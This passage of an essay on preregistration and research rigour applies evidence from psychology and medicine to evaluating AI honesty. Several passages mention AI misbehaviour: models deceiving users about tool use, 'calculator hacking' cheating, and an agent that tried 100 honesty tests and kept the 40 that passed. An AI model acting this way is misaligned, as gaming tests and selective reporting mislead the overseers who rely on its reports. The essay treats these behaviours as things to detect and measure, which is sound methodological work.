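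Psychologists adopted these practices after a large team repeated 100 published psychology studies in 2015. The team found a statistically significant effect in only 36 of the repeats, compared with 97 of the originals. One likely reason is *p-hacking*, trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. If a treatment does nothing and a scientist measures five unrelated outcomes, she has a 23% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95⁵). A plan that names one main outcome reduces that chance to 5%.

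### Fewer positive results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined what happened when registration became compulsory in medicine, using 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered before publication, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 published from 2000 onwards had been registered, and two (8%) did.

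Twelve of those 25 trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. Without registration, the investigators could have presented that as their main result, and Kaplan and Irvin think the success rate might then have looked much the same as before.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one rival explanation, since about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less room for new treatments to help, and the institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials.

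Their list of trials gives two more reasons for caution. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had started before the public registry opened in 2000, so registering could limit what they reported but not how they began. Also, about half of the earlier trials had a main outcome such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which is usually easier to improve than survival. Only four of the later ones did. This can't be the whole explanation, though. Among trials that mainly counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the share that found a benefit also fell, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. (Very large trials often disappoint anyway. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 of them, of which 33 found a significant benefit on the main outcome.)

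*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

Scientists may choose to write a registered report when they doubt a hypothesis or want to recheck someone else's finding, which could account for part of the gap. But the 96% for ordinary papers looks too high even without a comparison. Psychologists often aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. At that rate, only 80% of studies would succeed even if every hypothesis were true, so ordinary papers probably leave out some of what psychologists tested or make the results look better than they were.

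Preregistration without a journal's prior review has had much less visible effect. In one comparison, the share of positive results was 69% in 193 preregistered psychology studies and 68% in 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies were larger, though, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116.

The detail of the plan seems to matter. In *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Preregistered trials showed about as many signs of p-hacking as other trials, but those with a complete analysis plan showed significantly fewer. In the published version, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) add that many registrations contain no such plan, or too little detail to restrict what researchers do once they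 have the data. Here too, careful economists may be more likely to write careful plans, so the plans may not explain the whole difference.

### Departures that nobody mentions

Many researchers who publish a plan don't follow it. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked every paper that earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. They couldn't use 11 of the 38 plans because it was unclear which document was the final plan or the plan left out basics such as the statistical analysis.

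Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans exactly, and one departed from its plan but reported every change. The other 24 had at least one departure that the paper didn't fully disclose, most often in the analysis (13 studies) or in the rules for excluding data (12).

Some departures were trivial. One team, for example, mistakenly recruited 81 children instead of 80, and said so. Other departures may have improved the study. But a reader who doesn't know about a change can't judge whether the researchers made it for a good reason or because they disliked the first result.

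Adherence doesn't seem to have improved much since. In *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024) assessed 300 studies and found frequent undisclosed departures from the preregistered plans, with no change over time. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, only 28% of the papers either followed their plan or disclosed every change.

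Researchers may leave changes to their plans unreported partly because they fear losing credibility. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of the psychologists who had never preregistered worried that departing from a plan would make their study less credible. Among those who had preregistered, 17% said they had run into this problem. A team that wants honest records should therefore treat reported changes as normal. The simplest way is to include a section headed "What changed from the plan" in every report, where authors have to write "nothing" if they kept to the plan.

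Suppose the researcher with the 40 honesty tests planned to count misleading omissions as lies, and her final report counts only false statements. She may have good reasons, but if she doesn't mention the change, her colleagues will think the model passed a stricter test than it did.

### A paper about rigour

In November 2023, John Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that four laboratories had raised the replicability of 16 new findings to 86% by using large samples, preregistration and open methods. Other analyses had put the figure for such research at 30% to 70%, according to a news story, *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*. The Center for Open Science, which promotes preregistration and whose director was a co-author, announced the result under the title *the reforms are working*.

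The paper stated that the team had preregistered all its analyses (quoted in *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, 2023). Joe Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer looked at the plans and point out in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that the team had not preregistered the analyses behind the replicability figure. The project had also begun with a different question, whether studying an effect changes it.

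The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. Its notice cited "lack of transparency and misstatement of the hypotheses and predictions", among other problems. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica Hullman (2024) describes reviewing the case for the journal. The retracted paper also said that the laboratories had preregistered their pilot studies, but she could find plans for only a handful. Two earlier reviewers had already complained about how little the authors said about the pilots.

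The retraction shows that leading experts on preregistration can misdescribe their own plans, and that editors and reviewers can miss the error. The public archive made it possible to find the mismatch, but a few people had to spend many unpaid hours looking. The retraction doesn't show that rigorous practices fail. Even the original figure couldn't have shown which practices helped, because the laboratories had used several at once. Hullman concluded that people should preregister if it helps them, but shouldn't expect it to turn weak research into solid science.

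### Preregistration in AI research

*Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI conferences and journals do not require preregistration. Some researchers have tried it anyway. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) mentions a 2020 workshop that reviewed experiment plans before any results existed, and a short template that Hofman and colleagues proposed in 2023.

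Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on AI models need preregistration more than experiments on people do. A researcher can change the prompt, the model or the rule for discarding odd answers in seconds and for pennies, and need not report the versions she dropped. To show how much such choices can matter, Vaccaro tested whether language models anchor on a number they have seen, using 2,430 combinations of reasonable choices. Depending on the combination, the models anchored strongly, not at all, or in the wrong direction.

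Some economists draw the opposite lesson from low costs. If an experiment takes "$1 and 30 seconds", they argue, anyone who doubts the result can run it again. Vaccaro replies that rerunning the final version reveals nothing about earlier versions, and that reviewers with deadlines rarely test alternatives. Vaccaro's reply seems right for the honesty tests. A colleague could rerun all 40 and get the same passes without learning that the agent had tried 100 and kept 40.

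The most useful example for alignment is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave GPT-5.4 the openings of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and counted how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved in the next reply. They used these counts to forecast the post-release rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving users about its use of tools.

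They registered two main predictions about accuracy: that their forecasts would beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like the previous model, and that they would beat estimates based on "challenging prompts", which had made earlier models misbehave. The table gives the probability of results at least as favourable as those observed if the method had no real advantage.

| Version of the analysis | Against the previous model's rates | Against challenging prompts |
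|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered on 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Improved forecasts registered on 20 April, before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting two errors found later | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The first prediction failed. The second still passes the usual 0.05 threshold, but Williams and colleagues say it should not be called confirmatory, because they corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes. Both errors had favoured their method, and one was a typo that had changed a rate of about 268 per 100,000 replies to 74. Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that was 21 times as common after release as they had predicted.

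This is a good model for the researcher's own work. The team changed its method when it found a better one, filed the new version before looking at the answers, and reported how each change affected the result. Without those records, readers would have seen only one number, with no way to know how fragile it was. The method still relies on an AI grader, so it can't count lies the grader misses.

A few other papers from 2026 keep similar records. *Natural Ungrokking* lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score, and its authors trained some models that they have deliberately left unexamined for a later test. *IatroBench*, a test of medical answers, has a table comparing the registered analyses with those the team ran, including a check the team skipped. In *Alignment Backfire*, the first study was exploratory and the team preregistered the next three. These examples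 turned up in a search, so they are weak evidence of how common the practice is.

Alignment research has fewer institutions to support such rules. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes a registry linked to a journal that would promise to publish negative results. In the comments on *an alignment journal coming soon*, a reader asked whether the new Alignment Journal would accept papers on the strength of their experimental setup. Someone from the journal replied that this was probably low priority, given its cost, and that the journal would start with theoretical work, which should suffer less from publication bias than experimental psychology does. That is reasonable for theory, but it leaves the honesty tests without an obvious place to be published.

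### Rules on recording the use of AI

Journals have moved faster on disclosure. Under its *AI Policy* (2026), the *American Journal of Political Science* can reject a paper if its authors failed to disclose their use of AI. The American Astronomical Society's *Author Guidelines for Use of AI and LLMs in Manuscript Preparation* require authors submitting to its journals to disclose any use of a language model in preparing a manuscript. JLT, a small South African journal, goes further in its *AI policy* (2026), which requires authors to supply the exact prompt or a link to the conversation.

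The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning let reviewers and authors state a preference between two peer-review policies. One banned language models entirely, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to reach a verdict.

None of these rules would reveal that a researcher's confidence in a claim rose from 60% to 85% after reading an agent's report. The rules cover the text or what authors disclose afterwards, and a statement such as "We used Claude to analyse the results" can be true however much Claude influenced the authors' conclusions. Even the full prompt doesn't show what the author believed before writing it. A rule requiring researchers to record and date their judgment before consulting the AI would come closer, but it would probably have to come from their employers, since journals get involved too late.

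### What makes a rule hold

Rules seem to work best when someone outside the team can enforce them. A journal can reject the plan for a registered report, whereas *Psychological Science* awarded its early badges without reviewing the plans. This contrast fits the evidence on positive results, though it isn't an experiment. For the 40 tests, a colleague could hold the agent's report until the researcher sends their note, which would take the colleague a minute and remove the temptation to peek.

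A plan also has to be specific enough that others can tell whether the researcher followed it. Following "I will consider the results carefully" proves nothing, because the plan doesn't rule anything out. A researcher who writes "If the model makes one false claim about its own work, I will lower my estimate to 50% or less" can later be shown to have broken her plan. Templates help with this. Van den Akker and colleagues found that more comprehensive templates usually led to plans that another scientist could carry out.

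Automatic enforcement has limits. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* reports a failed attempt to have software check the project's rules each time an AI agent used a tool. Software can easily check that a note exists, but someone still has to read it.

The burden that rules place on researchers also matters. *Reproducibility* cites a survey in which researchers recommended preregistration but said it could cause stress and lengthen projects. If every minor decision needs a four-page form, people will fill in the forms without thinking or backdate them.

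A team can easily backdate a plan that nobody else holds. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the exact second at which its authors froze their plan, but acknowledges that only their private repository records the time. It also gives the plan's *hash*, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone edits the file. A hash published with the results shows that a copy of the plan is genuine, but not when the authors wrote it. Publishing the hash on the first day would have shown both.

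This is especially useful for safety work, where a company may not want to publish its tests. The company can send an outside evaluator a hash of its plan before the tests run, then show the evaluator the plan later, in confidence.

### Does planning get in the way of discovery?

Some methodologists think that preregistration gets too much credit. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, by Devezer and colleagues (2021), argues that preregistering a plan doesn't make statistics valid and that research can be valid without one. A strict plan can also lock researchers into a faulty analysis. In the survey on attitudes to preregistration, 54% of the psychologists who had never tried it were concerned about losing flexibility.

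This concern is reasonable in alignment, where much of the work is exploring what a new model does. Nobody could have registered a prediction about a kind of cheating that nobody had seen. A researcher who ignored a strange transcript because it wasn't in her plan would do worse research.

But a plan can still allow exploration. Vaccaro asks only that researchers label it and confirm any surprising result with a new, registered study. Her template also allows plans that branch, such as "if the models get fewer than 20% of the questions right in the pilot, we will make the context longer". Researchers also use the template to report how many prompts and models they tried first. This makes it harder to search for a result and then register the version that worked, although a dishonest researcher could still lie about the number.

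Devezer and colleagues are right that a plan can't fix a bad test. If the model recognised all 40 honesty tests, registering them in advance would have made no difference. A plan mainly prevents people from deciding what counts as good evidence after they have seen the evidence. An AI can easily influence that decision, because it may write a fluent report that proposes a new standard along with the results that meet it.

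### Choosing which judgments to protect

No team can apply every practice to every decision. A judgment should get more care when a mistake would do more harm or go unnoticed for longer, or when the decision can't be undone.

| Judgment | Cost of a mistake | When she would find out | Can she undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the script count passes correctly? | An afternoon | The same day | Yes | Ordinary testing |
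| Which experiment should come next? | A few weeks | Within weeks | Yes | A five-minute note |
| Does a training method reduce lying enough to publish? | Months of other teams' work | Within a year | Partly, with a correction | A registered plan and a blind analysis |
| Will the new model be honest in use? | Possible harm to many users | Perhaps never | Only partly | The full treatment |

For the 40 tests, the full treatment might take about 32 hours. These are rough guesses, which assume ten minutes per transcript.

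| Step | Who does it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write and register a plan, with a rule for reaching the conclusion | Researcher | 2 |
| Write notes before and after reading the transcripts | Researcher | 0.5 |
| Read all 40 transcripts | Researcher | 7 |
| Read them separately and write an assessment without AI | First colleague | 10 |
| Settle disagreements and check system records | Second colleague | 4 |
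| Get the AI drafts and check their new claims | Researcher | 4 |
| Read a random sample of the agent's log | Researcher | 3 |
| Compare the final report with the plan | Second colleague | 1 |

The blinded test with 20 pairs of accounts would add perhaps 15 hours. It measures how the agent writes, so the team could run it once per new version of the agent instead of for each judgment.

Whether the work is worth 32 hours depends on how many mistakes it prevents, which nobody has measured. If it lowers the chance of a wrong conclusion from 10% to 8%, it is worth doing when a wrong conclusion would do harm equivalent to losing more than 32/0.02 = 1,600 hours of work, a little less than one person's working year. Releasing a dishonest model to millions of people could easily do more harm than that, while picking the wrong next experiment rarely would. A lighter version, with two notes and ten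 randomly chosen transcripts, takes a little over two hours. If it prevents half as many mistakes, the threshold falls to about 220 hours.

A company can also make the decision easier to undo. It could release the model to 1% of users first and compare its behaviour with registered forecasts, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4. That would limit the damage from any lies that people can detect.

Before anyone sees the result, the team should decide how much care a judgment will get. Otherwise people will tend to spend the full 32 hours on disappointing results and accept welcome ones with little checking. Anthropic's decision to follow up only with the five staff who gave the worrying answer had this problem. The team should also pick about one in 50 of its routine judgments at random for the full treatment. If these often turn out to be wrong, the team is either misjudging which judgments need more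 care or checking the routine ones too lightly.
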